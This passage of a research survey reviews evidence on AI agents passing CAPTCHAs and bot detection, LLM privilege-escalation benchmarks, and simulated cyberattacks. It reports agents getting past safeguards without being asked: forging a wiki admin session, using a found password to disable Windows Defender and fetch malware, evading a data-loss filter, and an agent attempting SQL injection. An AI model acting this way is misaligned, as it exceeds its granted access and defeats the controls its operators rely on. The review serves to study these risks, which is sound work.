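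In other cases, the agent clicks accurately but never finishes the puzzle. In one puzzle, UI-TARS had to turn a picture in steps of 45 degrees until it matched the direction of a pointing hand. It went back and forth, stopped one step short and didn't submit anything. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, had this problem on most puzzle types. It averaged 56.6 percent on the four types that submit themselves, but no more than 0.5 percent on any of the 16 that require pressing a button. Versions of the model with three to four times as many parameters did no better. Qwen3.5-9B's overall score of 11.4 percent therefore reflects its tendency to stop early more than its visual ability.

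### A newer model and a trained one

CaptchaArena, published in September 2026, also tests a model released after those in HLL. Its test set contains 4,000 puzzles with new images, 200 for each of the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld. Every model saw screenshots and chose points on the screen directly, without Browser Use. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, solved 69.2 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.6 percent, and GPT-5.4 solved 49.4 percent. Two people who were new to the puzzles solved 94.1 percent between them, typically in about 8.5 seconds. Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025 and was well behind Anthropic's newer models by September 2026, so these scores do not show the best that agents could do at that time.

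The gap between Gemini and the two people was 25 points, about half the gap that Luo and colleagues had found 16 months earlier. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the puzzles, software and people all differed. The variation between puzzle types is more informative. On grids of separate photographs, which Zhang and colleagues built from a public collection of reCAPTCHA v2 images, the people scored 65.5 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 64.0. On puzzles that required marking every square an object covers in a single photograph, the people scored 73.5 percent and no model exceeded 12.5. An object's edge often barely enters a square, and one wrong square fails the puzzle.

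GPT-5.4 failed 77 percent of the time on a type of puzzle that shows a character labelled "DON'T CLICK ME" and asks the visitor to click anywhere else. The two people never failed it, and the untrained Qwen model, which could solve few other puzzles, passed 93.5 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,000 solved puzzles, each with screenshots, the correct actions and a written reason for every step. This training used four common data-centre graphics processors. The model's score rose from 11.4 to 70.5 percent, and further training by trial and error brought it to 71.7 percent, slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash. Much of the improvement came from learning to submit an answer, which the model did in 20.5 percent of its attempts before training and 96.8 percent after the first round.

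The skill did not transfer well to unfamiliar designs. The trained model scored 51.0 percent on a later release of Open CaptchaWorld, which had the same 20 puzzle types but different images and layouts. The 2,600 puzzles used to test Halligan were all of types the model had not been trained on. It scored 20.0 percent on that set, including 2 percent on copies of reCAPTCHA v2 and 5 percent on copies of hCaptcha. Halligan had solved 60.7 percent of the same set.

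The trained model solved 86.8 percent of the puzzles at least once in five tries. If its failures had been independent and spread evenly across puzzles, five tries would have been enough for nearly all of them, so it must have failed repeatedly on certain puzzles. Real websites usually offer a new puzzle after a failure, which would let an agent skip a difficult one, but they may also treat several failures as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues ran everything on their own servers, where the page checked only the answer. Their agents' simple clicks and drags cannot reproduce the mouse movements that behavioural detectors examine.

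## How deployed bot detection fares against AI agents

In late July 2025, screenshots on Reddit showed ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates its own browser, ticking Cloudflare's "I am not a robot" box during an ordinary task. *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists more than two dozen press articles about the episode but no independent verification. One of the articles, a column by Shelly Palmer, reports failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour.

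If the screenshots are genuine, they show the agent recognising the box, clicking it and reaching the next page, but not solving a puzzle. Cloudflare's check, Turnstile, examines the browser in the background, and the box is only the visible part. A few screenshots also can't show how often the same agent got stuck elsewhere.

It isn't certain that Turnstile failed when it let OpenAI's agent through. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare announced in *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* that developers' bots could identify themselves with a cryptographic signature. According to DataDome, a bot-detection vendor, OpenAI announced on July 25 that its agent would sign its requests. The earliest article in the OECD's list appeared on July 28. Cloudflare may therefore have recognised the agent and let it in on purpose, though nobody has shown that it did. A later test casts some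 doubt on this explanation. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent ChatGPT agent to a page behind Turnstile (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026), and the page kept "verifying" until the agent gave up or tried something else. If the agent was still signing its requests, the signature was not enough to get it into that site.

Nobody seems to have told the agent to pass the check, so the bypass was unrequested. It was very mild, though, because the user could have ticked the box themselves and the agent gained no access beyond what the user was entitled to.

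### A comparison by a company that sells bot detection

In October 2026, Roundtable published a comparison of five bot detection systems, including its own product, Proof of Human. It ran three AI agents and two scripted bots against each system, about 20 times per pairing. hCaptcha detected 16, 0 and 6 percent of the three agents' sessions, and Turnstile detected none. Google's invisible scoring system, reCAPTCHA v3, detected 95, 100 and 72 percent, but it missed every session of one scripted bot, which ran in a disguised browser.

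Detection rates based on 20 runs are imprecise. A product that detects none of 20 sessions could still have a true detection rate as high as 17 percent, and one that detects all 20 could have a true rate as low as 83 percent. The figures of 16, 6 and 72 percent are not multiples of five, so those pairings must have had slightly fewer than 20 runs. They fit three detections in 19 runs, one in 18 and 13 in 18, which give 95 percent confidence intervals of 3 to 40 percent, 0 to 27 percent and 47 to 90 percent. Even the lowest plausible rate for reCAPTCHA v3 is above the highest for hCaptcha, so chance does not explain the gap between the two products. Chance could explain why reCAPTCHA v3 detected one agent 95 percent of the time and another only 72 percent.

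These intervals treat every run as an independent trial, which probably makes them too narrow. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) also ran agents against live products 20 times per pairing. When they varied the browser, an invisible check let an agent in either at least 18 times out of 20 or never. If the agent, browser and network nearly determine the verdict, we learn little more from 20 runs with one browser than from a single run about what would happen with another.

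Roundtable also had a commercial reason to prefer tests on which its competitors did badly. Its earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, shows how test design can affect results. It covered 150 bot sessions per product and reported detection rates from 33 to 87 percent, with Proof of Human scoring highest. hCaptcha ran in a mode that shows a puzzle only to visitors it suspects, and Roundtable counted a session as detected if a puzzle appeared and the agent didn't solve it. Many agents refused to try, which raised hCaptcha's score even though most agents that did try solved the puzzle easily. Roundtable's founders, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, therefore call hCaptcha's result an upper bound.

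They also acknowledge that they did not measure how often each product mistook people for bots. Without that figure, a detection rate is hard to interpret, because a product that flagged every visitor would detect all the bots.

Roundtable's findings on reCAPTCHA v3 have also changed. Its earlier article *Proof of Human* claimed that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator agent, and the earlier benchmark reported that ChatGPT agent got past it too. By October 2026, reCAPTCHA v3 was catching nearly every session from two of the three agents. Google may have improved the product, or the agents may have run in browsers that Google had less reason to trust, which the university tests show can matter a lot.

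### The same agent in a different browser

Fayolle and colleagues built nine protected websites and tested six agents on them in early 2026, using 16 combinations of agent, model and operating mode. An agent succeeded if it got in and submitted a short form. Ten combinations got past reCAPTCHA v3 and 14 got past Turnstile, but only four got past Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that made them complete a visible challenge. Three combinations passed everything: OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, with either of two models, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. When an agent failed, the researchers gave it a second prompt that told it to change its behaviour if blocked, so the results show which barriers each agent could pass but not how reliably.

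Some of these agents have a stealth mode meant to hide the automation. All four set-ups using it failed reCAPTCHA v3, while the five ordinary set-ups of the same two agents passed. One agent's stealth mode made details of the browser inconsistent with one another. The other agent's traffic came from network addresses that Google and Cloudflare had already blacklisted. The disguised browser in Roundtable's comparison evidently avoided such mistakes, so disguise can help or hurt depending on how well it is done.

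To see what determines reCAPTCHA v3's score, Ousat and colleagues ran four agents in each of four browser setups: the automation browser that came with the agent, ordinary Chrome in a private window, Chrome signed in to a new Google account, and Chrome with the history and cookies of a long-used Google account. In the first three, every agent scored 0.1, far below the usual threshold of 0.5. In the fourth, the agents scored 0.7 to 1.0 on their successful runs. A few runs failed, but only because the agent didn't finish logging in.

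Turnstile admitted one of the four agents in every browser. It admitted two others once they switched to ordinary Chrome, even in a private window. It never admitted the fourth, which clicks by script without moving a pointer.

The table shows how many agents or set-ups each product stopped in the two university studies.

| Test | Stopped by reCAPTCHA v3 | Stopped by Turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues, all set-ups | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
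| Ousat and colleagues, automation browser | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Ousat and colleagues, long-used account | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

reCAPTCHA v3 looks either perfect or useless against the same four agents, depending on the browser, so Roundtable's 95 percent and its earlier report of a complete failure could both be accurate. A long-used account can't be the only way to pass, though, because simple scripted browsers passed reCAPTCHA v3 in tests by Fayolle and colleagues. They attribute this to browser settings close to those of real users. Their visits also came from a university network, and they believe its good reputation got much cruder programs past another Cloudflare product.

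This matters more for reCAPTCHA v3 than for its competitors because more sites use it. Ousat and colleagues examined the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four detection services on 35,786 of them. Of those, 67 percent used reCAPTCHA v3, 25 percent reCAPTCHA v2, 5 percent Turnstile and 3 percent hCaptcha. More sites use these services than the study counted, since many put the checks only on their login or payment pages.

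Ousat and colleagues then kept the trusted browser and tried four language models in each of two agents, running each combination 100 times. Every completed login scored at least 0.9, so using a weaker model did not make an agent look more suspicious, though it did make the agent less likely to finish. Completion rates ranged from 55 to 99 percent, and the failures came from agents that never submitted the form.

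### Why some real products are easier than HLL

In HLL, the benchmark by Song and colleagues, simulated checks on clicks and drags cut Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate to 23.8 percent. These checks measure how the agent solves a puzzle, while reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile usually show no puzzle and assess the browser and any data they have about its user. This difference may explain why the commercial products let agents through despite having far more data about their visitors.

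For example, HLL's rules would probably reject a slider moved by the agent that clicks without moving a pointer, because they require a continuous drag. reCAPTCHA v3 accepted this agent once it had the long-used account, but Turnstile, which is closer to HLL in this respect, never accepted it. Ousat and colleagues conclude that both reCAPTCHA v3 and invisible reCAPTCHA v2 ignore how an agent types and clicks. Their results support this only for v3, since two of the four agents failed the invisible v2 check even with the long-used account.

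Mouse movements may still affect the score in other circumstances. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which programs trained to move the mouse like a person evaded reCAPTCHA v3 up to 99.6 percent of the time. One of these attacks required months of training on the live service. An agent in a trusted browser got similar results with no such training, perhaps because the browser's history outweighed all other signals.

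Song and colleagues could also make their checks as strict as they liked, because HLL is a benchmark and has no customers. A shop would lose sales if it turned away everyone whose drag movements were unusual, so real products have to tolerate odd behaviour that a benchmark can count as failure.

Other signals could still reveal agents. Fayolle and colleagues report that they could distinguish every agent from people, and the agents from one another, by combining details of the network connection and the browser. The connection alone was enough to identify ChatGPT agent, which set up encryption in a distinctive way, but not agents that ran in the user's own Chrome, which connected much as a person's Chrome did. However, the study's human visits came from only two computers, so the results can't show how often the method would misclassify the general public's much more varied browsers. *FP-Agent*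 (2026) presents evidence that behaviour is critical for detecting browsing agents reliably.

### What a fall in attack traffic measures

hCaptcha (2026) gives a much more favourable account of its own product. It claims that websites regularly see 70 to 90 percent less attack traffic after they adopt its enterprise version, even if they already used other protection. This is compatible with a detection rate near zero for AI agents.

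Suppose a shop receives 100,000 abusive requests a day, 95,000 from simple scripts and 5,000 from agents. It installs a product that blocks nine out of ten script requests but detects none of the agents. The shop now receives 9,500 abusive requests from scripts and 5,000 from agents, so the total has fallen by 85.5 percent even though the number from agents hasn't changed.

The fall looks even larger if the shop counts only the requests it recognises as abusive. It then misses the 5,000 from agents and appears to have cut attacks by 90 percent. Timing can also exaggerate the effect, because companies often buy protection during an unusually heavy attack, and some of those attacks would have subsided anyway.

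A detection rate, however, doesn't measure deterrence. hCaptcha argues that puzzles make attacks slower and more expensive, so some attackers give up. A test of 20 agent sessions can't show this effect, because the researchers keep running the agent however much it costs. hCaptcha also recommends visible puzzles for sites under heavy attack and replaces puzzles that bots learn to solve. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, agents without a specialised solver often found hCaptcha's puzzle but couldn't complete it. The company's claim that its product reduces abuse is plausible, but it published the figure without the underlying data, and the figure doesn't distinguish agents from older bots.

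### Criminals and commercial solving services

Criminals can pay commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs without using an agent. Ousat and colleagues tested seven such services, which charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions. All seven produced valid reCAPTCHA v2 tokens in all 100 trials, and the six that offered Turnstile solutions did so just as reliably. Only two handled hCaptcha, and the success rate of one fell to 58 percent on hCaptcha's harder puzzles.

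The services succeeded against reCAPTCHA v3 only 23 percent of the time on average, and three never reached the threshold. A token from a service's own computers reflects a session that Google has little reason to trust. An agent has an advantage because it can work in a browser that Google trusts because of its history.

Some solving services answered in under ten seconds, which suggests automation, while others took long enough for people to be involved. Buyers see no difference. One large market for these services is credential stuffing, in which criminals try stolen usernames and passwords on many websites. Ousat and colleagues cite a study of 22 active credential-stuffing groups by Kasada, another seller of bot protection. The groups used solving services together with residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections, in 65 percent of the attacks. Bot detection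 was already in place at 85 percent of the organisations they targeted.

Free models may reduce the cost further. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* describes a solver the university built and tested on its own websites. The solver passed Turnstile on a contact form at the first attempt and solved reCAPTCHA v2 photo grids with a free model running on local hardware, though it sometimes needed several tries. The article gives no pass rates. It calls limits on repeated attempts, combined with checks on an IP address's reputation, the most effective current defence. hCaptcha sees a gap in this approach, because attackers with residential proxies can spread their requests over millions of addresses, each sending only one or a few a day.

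Legitimate agent companies use the same kind of proxies. Fayolle and colleagues found that the cloud versions of two commercial agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, each reached the researchers' websites through about 35 networks, which the researchers link to the American residential proxies the companies advertise. hCaptcha complains that some agent companies evade detection just as cybercriminals do. It also says it has detected fraud campaigns that were "likely using Perplexity Comet", an AI browser, but doesn't explain how it identified the browser.

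Comet's developers gave it some restraint. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, it declined to fill in any of the login forms over concerns about bypassing authentication. In a test that hCaptcha published in October 2025, however, Comet completed 15 of 18 abusive tasks. It once tried, unprompted, to insert database commands into a website's input, a standard hacking technique. Together, the five agents in that test completed 81 of 89 tasks. Some of the tasks, such as resetting another person's password, were plainly improper. An agent's refusal at one login page is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a differently worded request.

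### How much traffic comes from bots

Published estimates of bots' share of web traffic vary with what the companies count. Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates by Cloudflare and the security company Thales that bots produce between 30 and 50 percent of all web traffic. Prophaze, a security vendor, cites a 2026 Cloudflare figure of about 57.5 percent, but this covers only requests for HTML, the basic text and structure of web pages. A share of requests also differs from a share of visitors, because a program that copies a thousand pages makes a thousand requests, while a person who reads one article may make one.

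Most bot traffic does not come from agents. HUMAN, a company that sells bot protection, says automated traffic is growing eight times faster than human traffic (Edwards, 2026, *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports the company's finding that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. That category includes programs that collect training data or check prices. Traffic from agents and AI browsers grew much faster than traffic from either of those kinds of program, but remained a tiny percentage of the total.

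Even that small share is uncertain, because detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). They can easily count ChatGPT agent if it signs its requests, but they will usually count an agent as a person if it runs in its owner's Chrome, on a home connection and with a long-used account.

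## Laboratory tests of privilege escalation by language models

In these tests, a model already has an ordinary account on a computer and researchers tell it to obtain higher rights, so a success counts as a bypass under an offensive task. Security companies do the same job by hand in penetration tests, where they try to break into a client's systems with permission.

### Twelve machines with one fault each

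Happe, Kaplan and Cito built a set of test machines for *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) that researchers were still using in 2026. The figures below come from their later revision of the paper, which covers models released in 2023 and 2024.

The set consists of 12 Linux virtual machines, each secure except for one planted misconfiguration. The agent starts with a low-privilege account and has to become root, the administrator account that can do anything on the machine. On three machines, the low-privilege account can run a program with root's rights. On a fourth, it can start containers (programs walled off from the rest of the system) in a way that gives it control of the whole machine. Six machines have a weak, reused or carelessly stored credential for root. On the last two, root runs a scheduled job that the low-privilege account can tamper with.

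The agent, hackingBuddyGPT, runs a basic agent loop for at most 60 rounds. In each round, the model receives the history and outputs one command or one password to test. When the history exceeds about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), the program drops the oldest part.

In this basic form, GPT-4-Turbo gained root access on four of the 12 machines, Llama 3 70B on three, GPT-3.5-Turbo on two and Llama 3 8B on none. One conventional automated tool gained root access on two machines, and another on one. A professional penetration tester with seven years' experience succeeded on nine, taking about five minutes on each. The tester could browse the internet and download tools, and on one machine recognised a password from an earlier one, so the human score is a little too high for a strict comparison.

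Happe and colleagues then gave each model one hint per machine. GPT-4-Turbo solved eight machines, up from four, and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved six, up from two. The human tester, who received hints for the three unsolved machines, went from nine to 11. Happe and colleagues describe the hints as naming only a class of fault, as a checklist would. This is true of most of them, but the hints for the two scheduled jobs identified the exact file or folder that root's job used, so the model had little left to discover.

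Better memory helped GPT-4-Turbo as much as hints did. After every command, the program prompted the model to rewrite a short list of known facts, which replaced the raw history. GPT-4-Turbo again succeeded on eight machines instead of four, and the cost per successful machine fell from $5.45 to $1.54. Happe and colleagues noticed that the model also listed possible attacks, and they credit the improvement to this. The rewritten list did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. With both hints and the list, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on ten machines at $0.79 each, while the human tester cost $5.89 per machine at an average salary.

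The samples are small, with apparently one attempt per machine in each set-up. Chance could explain the doubling from four successes to eight (p = 0.22 on a standard test). The top and bottom of the model ranking are more certain than the middle.

### What the early models found and what they missed

GPT-4-Turbo solved the first four machines in every set-up that Happe and colleagues tried, often within five rounds. These were the machines with overly broad rights to programs or containers. On Linux, any account can list the programs it may run with special rights, so one routine query reveals the fault. Public catalogues explain how to abuse such programs, and they were probably in a large model's training data.

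Models had more trouble exploiting stored credentials because doing so requires connecting two facts. GPT-3.5-Turbo displayed a file containing root's password several times and searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. Models also found database passwords in settings files without testing whether root used the same one, a check human testers routinely make.

The machines with scheduled jobs were the hardest. An agent has to change something, wait for the job to run, and come back to use the result. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo found and altered the right script by round 21 but tried to collect the result before the job had run. The job ran every minute, but the model spent its last 35 rounds examining unrelated jobs and never checked again. In another run it succeeded about 30 rounds after altering the script, when a routine search turned up the result. Happe and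 colleagues couldn't tell whether the model remembered what it had done or was lucky. The human tester set up a file that would change when the job ran, and watched it. Even with the hint, neither the human tester nor any model solved the second scheduled-job machine, which also required specially named files.

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, looked more closely at where small models fail. They tested models that fit on one consumer graphics card against the same 12 machines. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each solved one. The researchers then added several aids, including reference material and a step in which the model analyses the last output before it acts. Each model solved two machines with these aids alone and eight with both aids and hints, as many as GPT-4o solved with hints alone.

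Probst and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding the fault rather than exploiting it. Without hints, no model they tested solved any of the three machines that leaked a credential through a settings file, the command history or a stored key. But finding a fault has to include recognizing it, because on seven of the 12 machines the small models located the fault and then ignored it or failed to use it. On one of these, models listed the dangerous program in their own output and kept probing harmless ones. Hints could also mislead. When a hint mentioned "bad" programs that ran with root's rights, Llama 3.1 8B identified the right one but refused to use it because it took "bad" as a warning.

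### The same machines two years later

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran current models ten times on each of the 12 machines and counted a run as a success if the agent became root within 20 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs, including those involving the two scheduled jobs, where difficulty with waiting had stopped GPT-4-Turbo.

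The table compares results from the three studies. Costs are per successful escalation.

| Model and set-up | Study | How successes were counted | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, raw history | Happe and colleagues | 60 rounds | 33% | $5.45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, rewritten facts | Happe and colleagues | 60 rounds | 67% | $1.54 |
| GPT-4o, no aids or hints | Probst and colleagues | best of three tries, 40 rounds | 42% | – |
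| Llama 3.1 8B, aids and hints | Probst and colleagues | best of three tries, 40 rounds | 67% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Normann and colleagues | every run, 20 rounds | 52.5% | $0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B after special training | Normann and colleagues | every run, 20 rounds | 93.3% | $0.002 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Normann and colleagues | every run, 20 rounds | 99.2% | $0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Normann and colleagues | every run, 20 rounds | 100% | $0.176 |

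Success rates depend on how attempts are counted and how many rounds a model gets. An agent that succeeds in 31 percent of its attempts on each machine would score 67 percent if one success in three attempts were enough. DeepSeek V3.2 rises from 52.5 to 92.5 percent when it gets 60 rounds instead of 20, so the newer models differ partly in speed.

The most surprising result in the table is that of the small Qwen model, which runs on a gaming graphics card. Happe and colleagues had judged models of about this size unfit for penetration testing. Normann and colleagues trained it on machines that a program generated with random names and passwords. The model first imitated 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which raised its success rate on the 12 test machines from 40.8 to 79.2 percent. It then practised by trial and error, with a reward for becoming root and a small bonus for speed,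 and reached 93.3 percent. The training cost about $121.

All eight of the trained agent's failures were on the container machine, which had the one kind of fault that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training. The agent usually recognised the opportunity and gained full rights inside a container, but didn't extend them to the machine itself. Gemma 4 31B, a larger free model without the special training, solved that machine in all ten attempts. The trained CAPTCHA solver in CaptchaArena was similarly weak on unfamiliar types of puzzle.

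When one version of the training used a reward that favoured finishing in few rounds, agents often tried familiar tricks in the first round, before they had looked at the machine. On generated machines that the model had not trained on, success within 20 rounds fell from a peak of 90 percent to 75 percent by the end of training.

Opus may have seen solutions to these machines in training, which would make its perfect score less informative. The machines have been public since at least 2024, and the paper by Happe and colleagues includes example solutions for most of them. Normann and colleagues kept the benchmark's details out of their own training data, but they had no control over Anthropic's. As a sample of possible runs on these 12 machines, 120 successes in 120 runs imply a true success rate above about 97 percent. They are much weaker evidence of how Opus would do on a machine with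 some other fault, though the small model's results suggest that an agent that knows a kind of fault can exploit it on a machine it hasn't seen.

### Company directories

Breaking into one machine is usually only a step in an attack on a company. Most large companies manage accounts and permissions in Microsoft's Active Directory, and whoever controls it controls nearly every computer on the network.

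Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on a free simulated Windows network called A Game of Active Directory. The network contains many security flaws, and programs imitate users by producing background traffic. The agent works from a Linux machine already on the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. They gave the agent no hacking handbook because preliminary tests showed that OpenAI's models already had the necessary knowledge from training.

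*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, October 2026) compared models working directly on the same simulated network with models working inside a harness. The harness is software that divides the attack among specialised agents, keeps track of what they have probably learned about the network and has several models vote. Models covered 96 to 100 percent of the attack techniques in the test with the harness and 21 to 54 percent without it. Without the harness, they also produced 3.2 times as many false positives, which are reported faults that don't exist. Between 90 and 97 percent of the harness's findings were correct.

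One independent researcher did the study, and covering a technique doesn't mean taking over the whole network in one uninterrupted attack. Still, the size of the gap agrees with what Happe and colleagues and Probst and colleagues found on single machines. The software around a model can matter about as much as the model itself.

### Cloud permissions

Attackers can use permissions to escalate privileges in the cloud, much as they use programs with special rights on a Linux machine. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an attack system called Zealot to test this in April 2026. A supervising agent directs three specialist agents, for infrastructure, web applications and cloud services, which share their findings.

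According to *Can AI Attack the Cloud?*, daily.dev's summary of the work, Zealot received one general instruction and attacked a closed test environment in Google's cloud. It used a flaw in a web application to obtain the application's cloud credentials, checked what they allowed, gave itself wider storage rights and copied data out of a database. Unlike the Linux machines, this target required several linked steps across different services. People occasionally had to step in, so the run wasn't fully autonomous.

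The Unit 42 team concluded that such attacks have reached what SC Media calls "functional maturity", but acknowledged that none of the techniques was new. Heath Renfrow of the security firm Fenix24 told SC Media that the result needs careful interpretation and doesn't demonstrate autonomous hacking in the wild. His caution is reasonable, because a proof of concept in an environment that its builders designed shows that a model can link the steps, but doesn't show how often it would succeed in somebody else's cloud.

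The kind of fault Zealot exploited is common, though. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions developers grant to serverless applications (programs a cloud company runs on demand) with the permissions those applications need. Of the real applications in the study, 18.8 percent had unnecessary permissions that would allow privilege escalation. To exploit these permissions, an intruder would first have to get into one of the applications.

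### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The longest of these tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18. The Decoder reported that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

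If every step of a long attack were equally hard and one failure ended it, an agent would have to succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time to complete three runs in ten, and 98.4 percent of the time to complete six in ten. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks. The need to succeed at every step also helps explain why the same model passed 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, yet usually failed to take over the network.

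In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. A difference between three and six could be due to chance (p = 0.37), so these results don't establish that the later version was better or that GPT-5.5 was worse. Still, by the spring of 2026, models from two companies could carry out the whole chain, whereas in Happe and colleagues' earlier tests, GPT-4-Turbo struggled to link two steps separated by a minute's wait.

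### No defenders, guaranteed faults and an order to attack

According to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*, AISI cautions that its results apply to weakly defended systems and that performance against hardened targets remains uncertain. On the Linux machines, too, nothing stopped an agent from acting conspicuously. Happe and colleagues saw every model repeat nearly identical commands, and Llama 3 8B searched for files in 369 of its 720 rounds. A security team would have a fair chance of noticing this activity. Newer models need fewer rounds and so leave fewer traces, but success rates on a network where nobody responds can't show how many attacks a security team would stop.

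Every machine in the Linux tests also had an exploitable fault, and the prompt told the agents to look for misconfigurations, so it made sense for them to keep trying. Normann and colleagues point out that they didn't measure false reports or whether an agent would stop on a machine without a fault. Machines without such a fault may be more common among real servers. Happe and colleagues asked two professional penetration testers about their choice of faults, and both found it representative of typical capture-the-flag exercises but not of company servers.

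All these agents attacked because people told them to. Happe and colleagues met no refusals, but Llama 3.1 8B refused in the tests by Probst and colleagues, who replaced it with a version from which other developers had removed the safety training. The replacement was sensible for measuring capability, but it removed the only sign of restraint in the experiment. None of these tests measures how often a model would escalate its own privileges during ordinary work.

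## Simulated workplaces in which no one asked for hacking

In March 2026 Irregular, a security company that evaluates models with the leading AI developers, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a test of whether agents break into systems during ordinary office work. Irregular built a network of real servers and applications for a fictional firm, MegaCorp, where agents looked things up in an internal wiki, ran a backup server and drafted social media posts. None of their system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before any task) mentioned security.

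### The wiki and the backup server

In the wiki work, a lead agent planned the research and passed tasks to an analyst agent, which could run code and had an ordinary wiki account. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, and added that only the upcoming shareholders' report contained the answer. Only administrators could open that report, so the analyst told the lead agent that it couldn't get access.

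The lead agent rejected this and sent back increasingly urgent orders, including one to use every exploit. The analyst then found a secret key that a programmer had left in the wiki software's source code. It used the key to forge an administrator session, the record the wiki checks to see whether an administrator has logged in. It then opened the report and passed on the answer.

On the backup server, a user asked an agent to download a file from a web address. The file was malware, and Windows Defender, the server's malware protection, blocked it. The agent tried to turn Defender off but lacked the rights. It then read the scripts in its tools folder and found an administrator's password in one that had nothing to do with downloads. It used the password to turn Defender off and completed the download.

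In the third scenario, two agents got a password past a filter meant to keep confidential data inside the company.

Irregular published the full prompts but did not name the models, describing them only as public production models from the frontier labs. It also gave no run counts or rates. The web summary of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* says the behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but the full report says the backup agent was very likely to give up once Defender had blocked the file, and it describes one run in which the agent succeeded. In the third scenario, the agents refused in most runs. One success could mean one run in five or one in five hundred, so the study shows that production models can do this without technical instructions from an attacker, but it shows very little about how often they do.

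### Whether anyone asked

"No one asked them to," Irregular writes in the summary. That is literally true of the people involved, but the agents' prompts came close to a request. The lead agent's prompt included instructions not to take no for an answer and to have its analysts "creatively work around any obstacles". The backup agent's prompt included an instruction not to accept errors for any reason. Neither prompt included a request to break in, but both included instructions for handling barriers, and neither gave stopping as an option.

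Only the wiki scenario starts from a request that an honest employee might make. In the full report, the user who wants the malware is an attacker who has got into the company's chat system, and the user in the third scenario openly demands that the agents publish login details.

Irregular also planted the faults. It wrote the wiki software with the key in the code and had the wiki's error page point readers to a list of earlier security flaws. Irregular says that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards, including following least privilege, but a company that keeps an administrator's password in an agent's tools folder is not following least privilege. In the same report, Irregular calls leaving secrets in files a common bad practice.

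Irregular thinks four things made the attacks more likely: freedom to run any code, prompts that give an agent a "sense of agency", error messages that act as bait, and pairs of agents that encourage each other. It says that urging agents to persist is standard practice because it helps them finish their tasks. If so, the results show how ordinary prompts can contribute to attacks. For example, a company may write "don't accept errors" with broken links and slow servers in mind, and its agent may apply the instruction to an access control.

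I find the complaint about planted faults the weaker of the two objections.

 

An agent needs a fault to get through, but not to try, and the backup agent tried to turn Defender off before it had found any password. Real systems also contain many such faults, as *Permissions on the Loose* found in its survey of serverless applications. The objection about the prompts is harder to answer. When the wiki first refused the analyst, the analyst stopped and reported the refusal. It attacked only after the lead agent, following its own prompt, pushed it to.

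Irregular could separate the two readings by running the same agents on the same tasks with three versions of the prompt: the original, a neutral one without the urgent phrases, and one that tells the agent to report any access error to the user. It would count attempts as well as successes, and would need about 75 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 20 percent rate from a 5 percent rate. If the attempts nearly vanished under the neutral prompt, the wording would be the main cause, and companies could remove much of the risk by editing a few sentences. If they continued at a similar rate, the tendency would come from the models. Irregular warns that adding a phrase such as "but not malicious" is not a reliable fix, but it published no figures for such a test.

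The wiki and backup cases count as unrequested bypasses under the grades of autonomy used so far, though both are close to the doubtful case of an instruction to "do whatever it takes". The third scenario is more mixed, because a person asked for the leak but the agents chose to evade the filter.

### Replaying ordinary coding tasks

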